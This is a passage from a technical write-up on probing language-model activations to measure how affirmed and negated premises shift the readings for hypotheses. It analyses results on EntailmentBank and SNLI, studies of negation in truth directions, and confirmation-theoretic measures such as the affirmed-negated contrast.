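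E4 tests something separate only if mentioning the premise makes the model use it. Suppose that the model doesn't use the season when given the hypothesis alone, and its belief in the hypothesis is 0.6. Any mention of winter, affirmed or denied, makes the model use the season and raises the belief to 0.76. The premise effect and the negated-premise effect are then both 0.16, so E3 is 1 and E4 is 0.

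Partial trust is also possible, between the opposed expectations. A reader might treat the text as one source among several, so that an affirmation raises belief in the premise from 0.8 to 0.9 and a denial lowers it to 0.7. The beliefs in the hypothesis are then 0.83 and 0.69. Measured from 0.6, r is 0.09 / 0.23, or about 0.39. An average of 0.39 over a dataset could come from partial trust in every item, or from a mixture in which the model ignores the denial in 39 per cent of items and follows it in the rest. A histogram of r would distinguish these cases.

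### Negating with "is incorrect" instead of "not"

Schouten and colleagues negate a premise with "is incorrect" rather than "not". This comes closer to denying everything the premise claims, because inserting "not" leaves a sentence's presuppositions, the things it takes for granted, in place. For example, "The fog has stopped hiding the road" and "The fog has not stopped hiding the road" both presuppose that the fog was hiding the road at some point. Calling the first sentence incorrect can reject that presupposition too, since a sentence can fail to be true because its presupposition is false.

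Inserting "not" also requires choosing where it goes. *Not another Negation Benchmark* gives the example "She didn't promise to help him", which leaves open whether she promised not to help him. An experimenter negating "She promised to help him" could write that sentence or "She promised not to help him", which makes a different claim. Using "is incorrect" avoids the choice and leaves the quoted words unchanged, so a change in the reading can't come from different wording inside the quotation marks.

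The drawback is that the text is less natural and its meaning depends on one word near the end. People also call a description incorrect when only a detail is wrong, so a denial can suggest that much of the description is true. Finally, the premise now ends in "incorrect", as does one of the two versions of the hypothesis. If this repetition made that version look more true, it would lower the readings of both entailed and contradicted hypotheses.

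The averages show no sign of that last problem. For logistic regression trained with affirmed premises on Llama 2 7B, the entailed and contradicted readings after negated premises are 0.60 and 0.40 on EntailmentBank, and 0.77 and 0.22 on SNLI. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 1, as the pairs after affirmed premises do.

### What negated premises do to the readings

This table covers the same Llama 2 7B probes as the earlier table for affirmed premises. It shows their average readings for entailed hypotheses after negated premises. Readings for contradicted hypotheses are roughly mirror images of these.

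| Method | Premises in training | EntailmentBank reading | E3 | E4 | SNLI reading | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | – | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| Logistic regression | none | 0.59 | 0.21 | 1.36 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| Mass-mean | none | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.28 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| CCR | none | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Logistic regression | affirmed | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
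| Mass-mean | affirmed | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| CCR | affirmed | 0.54 | 0.05 | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The datasets give opposite results after training with affirmed premises. On SNLI, logistic regression (layer 16) gives entailed hypotheses a reading of 0.51 without a premise, 0.93 after an affirmed one and 0.77 after a negated one. Denying the picture's description therefore raises the reading by 0.26, about 60 per cent as much as affirming it does. On EntailmentBank (layer 18), the readings are 0.92 after affirmed premises and 0.60 after negated ones, with E3 close to zero and E4 above 1, which fits a reader who trusts the text.

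The low E4 on SNLI is poor evidence that the model relies more on its own view of the premise there, because it has never seen the picture and has hardly any view of it. If the model gave the description a 1 per cent chance of being right, its marginal belief in the hypothesis would stay at about 0.51 after either kind of premise, but the actual reading rises a lot after both. The model does have a view of EntailmentBank's science facts, yet the reading follows the denial on that dataset. The low E4 on SNLI shows that the wording made little difference, which could have other causes.

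One possible explanation for the high reading is that affirmed-premise training never includes a negated premise. A probe could learn to detect whether the hypothesis matches the description, and adding "is incorrect" doesn't change the match. This can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression trained without premises also gives a high reading, 0.75. Another possible explanation is that a denied description still suggests what the picture is about. A reader told that "an elderly person kissing a white dog" is an incorrect description of a picture may reasonably suspect that the picture contains a person and a dog. E3 counts any resulting rise in the reading as an error, although 0.77 seems too high to reflect only a suspicion.

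Logistic regression with no-premise training is "double wrong" on SNLI. Its average reading for entailed hypotheses is 0.67 after affirmed premises and 0.75 after negated ones. For contradicted hypotheses, the average is 0.32 after affirmed premises and 0.24 after negated ones. Negated premises thus move the readings further in the direction that only affirmed premises should move them. Schouten and colleagues connect this to the regularities in SNLI that make its labels predictable from the hypothesis alone.

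The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 accounts for negated premises a little better on SNLI. When trained on affirmed premises, logistic regression gives entailed hypotheses scores of 0.93 and 0.73, and E3 falls from 0.63 to 0.47. On EntailmentBank, the scores are 0.90 and 0.67, E3 is 0.13, and E4 is exactly 1.00.

### A check on the EntailmentBank baseline

For the logistic-regression probe in layer 18, the reported EntailmentBank scores are 0.08 for E3 and 1.16 for E4, which are hard to reconcile with the averages. The results table gives a baseline of 0.50, so negated premises seem to raise the average for entailed hypotheses to 0.60. From these averages, one would expect an E3 of about 0.10 / 0.42 = 0.24 and an E4 of about 0.32 / 0.42 = 0.76.

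This is probably because this baseline pools entailed and contradicted hypotheses. Pooling is harmless for the corresponding SNLI probe, because the two groups are hard to tell apart without the description. For that probe, the averages predict an E3 of 0.62 and an E4 of 0.38, close to the reported 0.63 and 0.42. On EntailmentBank, pooling can hide a difference between right and wrong answers that exists before any premise is given.

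Schouten and colleagues don't report separate baselines, but the E4 score can be used to estimate them. For entailed hypotheses, 1.16 should be roughly (0.92 − 0.60) / (0.92 − p(h)), and for contradicted ones, whose readings are 0.10 and 0.40, roughly (0.40 − 0.10) / (p(h) − 0.10). This gives

- entailed: p(h) ≈ 0.92 − 0.32 / 1.16 ≈ 0.64
- contradicted: p(h) ≈ 0.10 + 0.30 / 1.16 ≈ 0.36

With these baselines, negated premises slightly lower the scores of entailed hypotheses, from 0.64 to 0.60, and raise those of contradicted hypotheses from 0.36 to 0.40. The apparent rise in the table for entailed hypotheses becomes a small fall, which is the direction a reader who trusts the text should move.

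The sum of the two scores supports the same conclusion. A pair's scores sum to exactly 1 if its negated reading lies between its baseline and its affirmed reading. The reported sum is 1.24, so some negated readings must lie outside that range, and because E3 is so low, most of these are probably below the baseline. Calculating the entailed baseline the same way for the other two methods with affirmed-premise training gives about 0.59 (mass-mean) and 0.61 (CCR), both above the readings after negated premises.

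This is only suggestive, because the scores are trimmed means of ratios, and a mean of ratios can differ from the ratio of the means. Averaging the baselines separately for right and wrong answers would settle the question.

If the estimate is right, affirming the premises adds about 0.28 and denying them subtracts about 0.04. A coherent reader who accepted that basic science facts are false should show a much larger drop, even allowing for the complication of several premises. The readings look more like those of someone who ignores the denied premises than someone who believes the opposite. In the New York item, accepting both denials would make June the better answer, but an average of 0.60 still favours the correct answer.

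The readings could also fall without any change in belief. Calling a true science fact incorrect conflicts with what the model learned in training, and *How Context Shapes Truth* finds that conflicting context turns the truth direction further from its no-context position than agreeing context does. A fixed θ might then separate true from false less well, which would move the readings towards 0.5. Both explanations fit the small fall from 0.64 to 0.60.

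### Instruction tuning in OLMo

Schouten and colleagues also compare OLMo 7B with its instruction-tuned version. They train probes on EntailmentBank without premises and compute the log ratio of E3 to E4 at each layer, which is zero when the two errors are equal. In the later layers, E4 is larger relative to E3 in the instruction-tuned model, so the probe readings depend more on whether the prompt affirms or negates the premises. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when these conflict with its own evaluation.

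Work on newer models gives this some support. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising that share from 20 to 80 per cent should move the log-odds of an ideal observer's answer by 2.77. With one wording, the log-odds moved by 1.35 in the base version of OLMo 2 and by 4.37 in the post-trained version. Five of the six models used the stated share too little before post-training and too much after it. However, the post-trained models gave more extreme answers in general. Relative to how much its answers varied between texts, OLMo 2's response to the stated share hardly changed after post-training with the same wording.

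A rival explanation, from the same study, is that instruction tuning improves how models use negation. Laubrock tested the models on true and false geographical statements that contained a negation. Linear probes could read the truth of these statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use that information in their answers, and post-training fixed this. By the middle layers, the fix was located at the positions after the statement. In the premise experiments, the hypothesis also comes after the negated sentence, so a similar fix could make the reading for the hypothesis more sensitive to "is incorrect" without making the model any more trusting. The comparison is loose because Laubrock's negations were in the statement the model had to judge, not in a premise before it.

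SNLI could help distinguish between the explanations. The model has no evaluation of the picture for the text to override, so a greater tendency to let text override its evaluations should make little difference on SNLI. If instruction tuning lowered E3 on SNLI as much as it changed the readings on EntailmentBank, better handling of negation would be the more likely cause.

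## How models encode negation

With logistic regression trained on affirmed premises, denying an SNLI picture's description raised the probe's reading of an entailed hypothesis more than half as much as affirming it did. The model may register the denial, but the denial may have little influence on what the model represents as true. Alternatively, the activations at the layer the probe reads may reflect the words inside the quotation marks and hardly reflect the word "incorrect" that follows them. The reading is high in both cases, so E3 and E4 can't distinguish them. Research on single negated sentences gives some idea of when the second explanation is plausible.

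### Probes that failed on negated sentences

The drop in accuracy on negated sentences mentioned earlier comes from Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network, on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained it on statements about subjects such as cities, animals and companies, and tested it on science facts. Accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent, depending on the layer. On negated versions of some of these facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent.

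About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe that had learned nothing relevant would have scored about 50 per cent. The probe scored 37 per cent, and reversing all its answers would have given 63 per cent. Its output partly followed whether each statement would be true without its negation.

In a second test, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original science facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that coincides with truth only in the training data. But the negations made up only about 3 per cent of the enlarged training set, so a feature that failed on all of them would have added little to the probe's training loss.

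### The general and the polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to two directions in the activations. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and statements on six subjects, each in an affirmative version and a version with "not". They approximate the activation of a statement as

x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

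A simpler description than the one Bürger and colleagues use is that t_P encodes the truth of a sentence's content, without any "not", while t_G encodes the truth of the whole sentence. This is because the product τ·s is 1 whenever the content is true. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so the product is (−1)(−1) = 1, the same as for "Paris is in France". A negated premise likewise combines content that may be true with a line that denies it.

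Bürger and colleagues fit both directions at once by least squares, which means choosing the t_G and t_P that minimise the total squared distance between the approximated and the actual activations. If the four combinations of true, false, affirmative and negated are equally common, the solution is easy to write down. Let d_A be half the difference between the average true and the average false affirmative statement, and let d_N be the same for negated statements. Then

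t_G = ½(d_A + d_N) and t_P = ½(d_A − d_N)

A mass-mean probe fitted on affirmative statements alone uses only d_A, which is the sum t_G + t_P. Suppose that activations have just two dimensions, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and that μ is zero. The affirmative statements then give a direction of (1, 2), while a balanced set gives (1, 0):

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Dot product with (1, 2) | Dot product with (1, 0) |
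|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative-only probe classifies the first two rows correctly and the other two incorrectly. It gives "Paris is not in France" a 0.95 probability of being true. The balanced probe classifies all four rows correctly, although its dot products are smaller.

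How badly the affirmative-only probe fails depends on the lengths of the two directions. Its dot product with a true negated statement is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

which is 1 − 4 = −3 in the example. If t_P is longer, the probe is reversed on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it is at chance, and if t_G is longer, it works.

In Llama 3 8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. On subjects left out of the fit, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in five other models, including the 13-billion-parameter chat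 version of Llama 2.

True and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate only along t_G, not along t_P. Bürger and colleagues infer that the model doesn't always treat a statement as either affirmative or negated. Nobody has checked whether statements with "is incorrect" separate along t_P the way statements with "not" do.

### The layer at which negation takes effect

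Bürger and colleagues took their activations from layer 12. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* repeats the analysis at every layer of a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. It fits probes on affirmative statements about the locations of cities and tests them on the negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes are almost perfect on affirmative statements but have an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe works on both.

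The lengths of the two directions change to match. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 they explain about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 t_G explains more while t_P's share declines. A direction's share of the variance grows with the square of its length, so the formula above predicts reversal at layer 7, chance at layer 12 and success in later layers. Bürger and colleagues did find that the affirmative direction failed to separate negated statements at layer 12. The study concludes that their two-dimensional picture captures a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth.

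An AUROC near 0 on the negated test set requires detailed information about which city belongs to which country, so the study's claim that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity does not quite follow from its result. Every statement in that set contains "not", so a probe that detected only polarity would score them all alike and have an AUROC of 0.5. The early layers seem to have the information about cities and countries but lack the effect of "not" on it. They may not contain a judgment of truth either, since a simple association between "Paris" and "France" would produce the same ranking.

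This evidence is limited because the negated statements are all about cities and the variance figures come from one model. The layer numbers shouldn't be applied to other models without a new test.

### Differences between models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that the failure on negation is due more to the model than to the probe. For each of the six subjects, it trains four types of probe on affirmative statements and tests them on the negations of those statements, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. On Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the probes fail on all six subjects. They succeed on four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B (with and without instruction tuning), on five for Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. From Llama 2 13B Chat onwards, the type of probe makes little difference.

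The passing threshold of 0.5 is low, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would be of little use. The study also tests only one layer of each model, the one where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each group. For the 7B, 8B and 13B models, this is layer 12 or 13. In Llama 3.1 8B, t_G and t_P are equally long at about that layer, so small differences between subjects could decide which ones pass. Llama 2 7B might fail because it never represents negated truth consistently, or because it does so a few layers after the one tested. Testing every layer of each model would show which explanation is correct.

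This matters for premise effects because Llama 2 7B is the main model in the experiments of Schouten and colleagues. Their own results suggest that it does process "is incorrect" a few layers later. They fit logistic regression on the difference between the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of each hypothesis. In the notation above, if the content is true, that difference is

(t_G + t_P) − (−t_G + t_P) = 2·t_G

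plus a constant for the change of wording. The polarity-sensitive part cancels, so the probe can succeed only if the model has combined the last word with the content. The probe from layer 16, trained without premises, reached 93 per cent accuracy on EntailmentBank. It is therefore unlikely that Llama 2 7B fails to register the word "incorrect" altogether.

### Replacing the negation with a meaningless marker

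If the word "not" contributes meaning, replacing it with nonsense should change a probe's readings. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) ran this test in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, using 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Their method, polarity-aware CCS, fits an ordinary CCS probe, then scores its consistency across pairs of opposed statements, one harmful (usually a stereotype) and one safe.

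Each statement appears once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No", which gives four probabilities. With a for the safe statement, b for the harmful one, and + and − for the two answers, the contradiction index is

p(a⁺)·p(b⁺) + p(a⁻)·p(b⁻)

It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives 0.92 to the safe statement with "Yes" and 0.14 to the harmful one with "Yes", and the "No" versions get 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. A second score, polar consistency, checks that accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other:

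½[ (p(a⁺) − p(b⁻))² + (p(a⁻) − p(b⁺))² ]

This score is negative if the "Yes" versions favour one statement and the "No" versions favour the other. In the example it is 0.0036, close to the ideal of zero. A probe that returns 0.5 for everything would also score zero, but its contradiction index would be 0.5, so the two scores have to be read together.

In one dataset, the two statements in each pair differ only by a negation. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with "ttt", so that "are not inferior" became "are ttt inferior". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Using a mix of negated and rephrased pairs instead of only negated pairs changed the two measures by only 0.030 and 0.073. Models that didn't separate harmful from safe statements well showed no such drop. Only 1.6 per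 cent of layers in the smaller models reached an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 28 per cent in the larger ones. Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy and better scores on both measures.

Removing the word "not" would also affect a probe that merely detected that word. In this dataset, though, detecting "not" would barely help to separate harmful statements from safe ones, because it appears in 52.8 per cent of the harmful statements and 47.5 per cent of the safe ones. Still, these probes separate harmful statements from safe ones rather than false from true, so the evidence that they track the truth of negated facts is indirect.

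Schouten and colleagues don't include this control, but it would be easy to adapt to premises. An experimenter could add a third version of each premise, such as 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is ttt'. If the readings after "ttt" and "incorrect" were the same, the denial itself would have had no measurable effect. If the reading after "ttt" were close to the reading after "correct", and the reading after "incorrect" were well below both, the denial would have had an effect that a meaningless word does not.

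### From negated sentences to negated premises

All of these studies negate the sentence that the probe reads, whereas a premise experiment negates the sentence before it. Applying their results to premises is therefore an inference, and there are three reasons to be careful with it.

A premise's negation affects the hypothesis in later layers than its content does. In each layer, a token can draw only on what earlier tokens contained in the previous layer. If the model first represents a premise line as false at layer 12, the hypothesis can't reflect this until layer 13. A negated-premise effect in an early layer is therefore likely to reflect the content alone, even if the model handles negation well in later layers.

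The position of the negation also differs. In "Paris is not in France", the word "not" comes before "France", so the activation for "France" can reflect it. In Schouten and colleagues' prompts, "incorrect" comes after the whole quoted sentence. Because information moves only forwards, the activations inside the quotation marks are identical whether the premise is affirmed or negated, and they can directly influence how the model processes the hypothesis. A model could represent the denial correctly at the word "incorrect" while the undenied content still affects the hypothesis. Putting the denial first, as in 'The following statement is incorrect: "..."', would test this. If the negated-premise effect changed a great deal, the original effect would reflect how the model encodes negation more than what it believes.

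Finally, the single-sentence studies use facts that the model may know. SNLI premises are descriptions that the model cannot verify, so it has no prior judgment for "incorrect" to reverse. To follow the denial, it has to treat the description as false for the rest of the text, and t_G and t_P were not fitted to measure this. EntailmentBank is more like the single-sentence studies, and the readings there do respond to the denial.

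### Choosing the layer and balancing the training data

One way to choose a layer is to probe the premises before the hypothesis. On EntailmentBank, both use the same "is correct" and "is incorrect" frames, so a probe fitted on both frames can be applied at the last word of each premise. If the probe scores true content marked "incorrect" as false at some layer, later layers are suitable for studying the effect of negated premises, although the model may still fail to carry the result over to the hypothesis. At layers where the probe doesn't do this, a negated-premise effect is weak evidence about belief. This check is particularly worth running before interpreting results for Llama 2 7B, given the failures at layers 12 and 13.

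The training data should contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, with true and false ones equally common in each group. Otherwise the fit mixes t_P into the truth direction. In Bürger and colleagues' tests, logistic regression fitted on balanced data reached about 95 per cent accuracy on topics left out of training, and the mass-mean probe reached 92 per cent. Schouten and colleagues' hypotheses already have this balance, since each appears in a "correct" and an "incorrect" version.

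When a probe is trained only on affirmed premises, the fit can't separate what the premise content supports from what the text supports, because the two always agree. Suppose that an affirmed entailing premise shifts the hypothesis's activation by u + v, where u reflects a match with the content and v reflects what the text claims, and that negating the premise changes the shift to u − v. A probe fitted only on affirmed premises would use the direction u + v, so its dot product with the activation would change by ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² after a negated premise. If u is twice as long as v and at right angles to it, this is 60 per cent of the change after an affirmed premise. A probe could therefore produce a result like the one on SNLI even though the activations contained the denial, as v. This does not explain the high readings after no-premise training.

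Adding negated premises to the training data would help separate u from v, but a supervised probe would then need a label for each hypothesis that follows a denial. In the New York item, "December" is factually correct, but someone who accepted both denials would choose "June". Labelling by the facts trains the probe to disregard denials, and labelling by the text trains it to follow them, so either choice predetermines the result that the experiment was supposed to find. On SNLI, a denied description usually leaves the hypothesis open, so neither label is right. CCS and CCR avoid this problem because they use no labels. An experimenter could fit them on equal numbers of affirmed and negated premises, then use hypotheses without premises to determine which end of the direction represents true.

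## Combining affirmed and negated premises

Comparing an affirmed premise with its negated version helps rule out word matching as the cause of a premise effect. But different ways of combining affirmed and negated premises measure different things.

One way is to pool them. The experimenter tests hypotheses after affirmed premises and after negated ones, and averages all the effects. Another is to subtract, which gives the affirmed-negated contrast:

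contrast = p(h; q⁺) − p(h; q⁻)

The difference between the measurements with the affirmed and negated premises equals the premise effect minus the negated-premise effect, because the baseline cancels. An experimenter can also affirm one premise and negate another in the same prompt, for example by calling "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" correct and "December is during the winter for New York" incorrect.

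Schouten and colleagues tested only prompts that call every premise correct or every premise incorrect. Their published averages are enough to calculate contrasts, but prompts that call some premises correct and others incorrect would need new runs.

### How a coherent reader responds to both

Suppose a coherent reader trusts whatever the text claims. Let π be the reader's belief in the premise beforehand, P(Q). Let a be their belief in the hypothesis if the premise is true, P(H | Q), and b their belief in it if the premise is false, P(H | not-Q). The baseline is again the weighted average of the two, a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) lists as "mixing":

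P(H) = πa + (1 − π)b

The reader's belief becomes a after the affirmed premise and b after the negated one. Subtracting the baseline from each gives

- premise effect: a − P(H) = (1 − π)(a − b)
- negated-premise effect: b − P(H) = −π(a − b)
- contrast: a − b

Schouten and colleagues don't give this derivation, which is a new application of the textbook rule. It shows that π determines how the contrast is split between the two effects but doesn't change the contrast itself. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3:

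| Prior belief in the premise (π) | Baseline | Premise effect | Negated-premise effect | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | +0.57 | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | +0.03 | −0.57 | 0.60 |

In the bottom row, the reader's judgment depends heavily on the premise. Affirming the premise adds only 0.03 because the reader already believed it, so an experimenter who used only affirmed premises might conclude that the premise hardly matters. This is a risk on EntailmentBank, where the premises are science facts that the model may know. Descriptions of unseen pictures belong near the top row, where an experimenter who used only negated premises could make the same mistake.

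E4 is the size of the contrast divided by the size of the premise effect. For a coherent reader who trusts the text, E4 is 1/(1 − π), which is 2 when π is 0.50 and 20 when π is 0.95. E3 is zero in both cases. A very high E4 can therefore come from a reader who was sure of the premise and then fully accepted its denial.

The two effects also imply a value for π, which is the negated-premise effect divided by the contrast, with the sign reversed. An experimenter could compare this value with the probe's reading of the premise. If the two differ, the probe's readings are not those of a coherent reader who trusts the text.

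For logistic regression trained with affirmed premises on EntailmentBank, the estimated effects of +0.28 and −0.04 imply a π of 0.04 / 0.32, or about 0.13. That would be a strangely low degree of belief in basic science facts, so it is another rough sign that the model accepts denials less readily than affirmations.

### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers encountered the same difficulty when they tried to measure how strongly evidence E supports a hypothesis H. A standard choice is the difference measure, P(H | E) − P(H), which has the same form as the premise effect. Christensen (1999) explains in *Measuring Confirmation* that this measure has a serious flaw, called the problem of old evidence, which he credits Clark Glymour with pointing out. If someone is certain of E, P(H | E) equals P(H), so by this measure E supports nothing. Even without certainty, the measured support shrinks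 as people become more confident in E.

Christensen's example is a fair die that has landed out of sight. The evidence is that it shows a low number (1, 2 or 3), and the hypothesis is that it shows an odd number. The probability of odd is 2/3 if the number is low and 1/3 if it is high. At first, the difference measure is 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17. If the agent then becomes 99 per cent sure that the number is low, the probability of odd rises to about 0.663 and the difference measure drops to about 0.003, even though the connection between low and odd numbers hasn't changed.

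Christensen corrects for this by dividing by the probability that the evidence is false:

[P(H | E) − P(H)] / P(not-E) = P(H | E) − P(H | not-E)

The right-hand side has the same form as the contrast. In the die example, it equals 1/3 both before and after the agent becomes confident.

Christensen also derives this measure by adding two kinds of support. The first, P(H | E) − P(H), is the support E would add if the agent became certain of it. The second, P(H) − P(H | not-E), is the support the agent's present belief in E already provides. For a reader who trusts the text, affirming a premise therefore measures how much support it could still add, and denying it measures how much it already provides.

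Other ways of comparing beliefs before and after the evidence have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a relative distance measure, which adjusts for high baselines by dividing a rise in belief by the room left above the baseline. In the table above, it still falls from 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 to 0.03 / 0.13 = 0.23 as π goes from 0.50 to 0.95. Christensen shows that the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, falls from 2 to about 1.01 in the die example.

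However, the contrast isn't a better premise effect for every purpose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes' Theorem*, James Joyce, who defended the same measure in 1999, acknowledges an objection from Branden Fitelson. Fitelson's objection is that a measure of added support should rank one piece of evidence above another if learning it would make the hypothesis more probable than learning the other, and the contrast doesn't always do so.

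For example, suppose the baseline is 0.60. One premise gives 0.90 if true and 0.30 if false, and another gives 0.80 if true and 0.10 if false. Affirming the first premise adds more (0.30 against 0.20), but the second has the larger contrast (0.70 against 0.60). An experimenter should use the premise effect to find out what adding a premise to a prompt will do. The contrast is better for measuring how much the judgment depends on whether the premise is true.

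### Averaging the effects

The plain average of the two effects is a poor measure of how strongly a reader responds. For a coherent reader who trusts the text, it is

½[(1 − π)(a − b) − π(a − b)] = (½ − π)(a − b)

In the three rows of the table, this gives +0.27, 0 and −0.27. The reader in the middle row changes their belief by 0.30 after each premise, yet the average is zero.

The average effect also depends on the share of items in the dataset that have affirmed premises. If that share is k, the average is (k − π)(a − b). With π at 0.80, the average for the same reader is positive when 90 per cent of the premises are affirmed and negative when 70 per cent are. It is zero when k equals π, because a coherent reader can't expect new evidence to move their belief in a particular direction.

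Averaging absolute values prevents this cancellation. For the same reader, the result is ½|a − b|, or 0.30 in every row of the table. But this average also counts changes unrelated to the denial. In an earlier example, mentioning winter raised the belief from 0.60 to 0.76 whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. The average absolute effect is then 0.16, even though the word "incorrect" made no difference. For any single item, the average absolute effect equals the size of the signed average or half the size of the contrast, whichever is larger, and you can't tell which from the number alone.

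A measure of how much context changes a model's answers has the same limitation. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define the persuasion score of a context as

Σ p(answer | context, question) · log( p(answer | context, question) / p(answer | question) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities with and without the context. It is zero if the context changes nothing and positive otherwise, whichever way the answer moves. It also measures the model's output, not a probe's reading of its activations.

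The persuasion score has no sign, so it can be the same whether a negated premise raises or lowers a probe's reading. On SNLI, logistic regression trained with affirmed premises had a baseline reading of 0.51 for entailed hypotheses and a reading of 0.77 after negated premises. If "true" and "false" are the only possible answers, the score for this change is 0.14. It would also be 0.14 if the negated premises had lowered the reading to 0.25.

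The problem of old evidence also affects the score. In the bottom row of the table, the score is 0.004 for the affirmed premise and 0.86 for the negated one.

Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on questions about 122 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country. For each kind, they wrote 600 contexts, split equally among plain statements, emphatic statements beginning with words such as "Definitely", and statements containing "not". They averaged the persuasion scores over contexts to get a susceptibility score, which measures how easily contexts change the model's answers about a given person or place. This unsigned measure pools affirmed and negated contexts. It suits their purpose of measuring how much the model relies on context, but it doesn't show whether the model followed each context correctly.

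Their own test suggests this could matter for judgments of truth. They checked whether contexts that persuaded a 6.9-billion-parameter model to give the context's answer had higher persuasion scores than contexts that left the original answer in place. The difference was significant for 59 per cent of open questions but only 34 per cent of yes-no questions, perhaps partly because the score doesn't show whether a context made an answer more or less likely. If the probability of "yes" starts at 0.60, a context that raises it to 0.90 scores 0.23, while one that reverses the answer by lowering it to 0.30 scores only 0.18.

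In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) later proposed a measure that includes the direction of the change. They choose a target distribution of answers and use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the context shifts the model's original distribution towards it. This distance depends on how much probability has to move and how far. With only two answers and "true" as the target, the reduction in distance equals the rise in the probability of "true", so it has the form of a premise effect.

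### What the contrast hides

The published readings give these contrasts for entailed hypotheses in Llama 2 7B, using each method's most accurate layer:

| Method | Premises in training | EntailmentBank contrast | SNLI contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | – | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | none | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| Mass-mean | none | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| CCR | none | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | affirmed | 0.32 | 0.16 |
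| Mass-mean | affirmed | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| CCR | affirmed | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The contrast needs no baseline, so the pooled EntailmentBank baselines don't affect it. After training with affirmed premises, all three methods respond about twice as much to the change of polarity on EntailmentBank as on SNLI. The premise effect, however, can be larger on SNLI. For logistic regression, it is 0.42 on SNLI and about 0.28 on EntailmentBank, where the baseline is estimated.

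On SNLI, none of the probes trained without premises has a positive contrast.

But the contrast leaves out any change that both polarities have in common. For logistic regression trained with affirmed premises on SNLI, the readings of 0.93 and 0.77 against a baseline of 0.51 give effects of +0.42 and +0.26. Splitting them into a shared shift and a contrast, which Schouten and colleagues don't do, gives

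- shared shift: ½(0.42 + 0.26) = 0.34
- contrast: 0.42 − 0.26 = 0.16

The premise effect is the shared shift plus half the contrast (0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42), and the negated-premise effect is the shared shift minus half the contrast (0.34 − 0.08 = 0.26). A different probe with readings of 0.59 after affirmed premises and 0.43 after negated ones would have the same contrast of 0.16 but a shared shift of zero. Its readings would move in opposite directions from the baseline, as they should for a reader who trusts the text.

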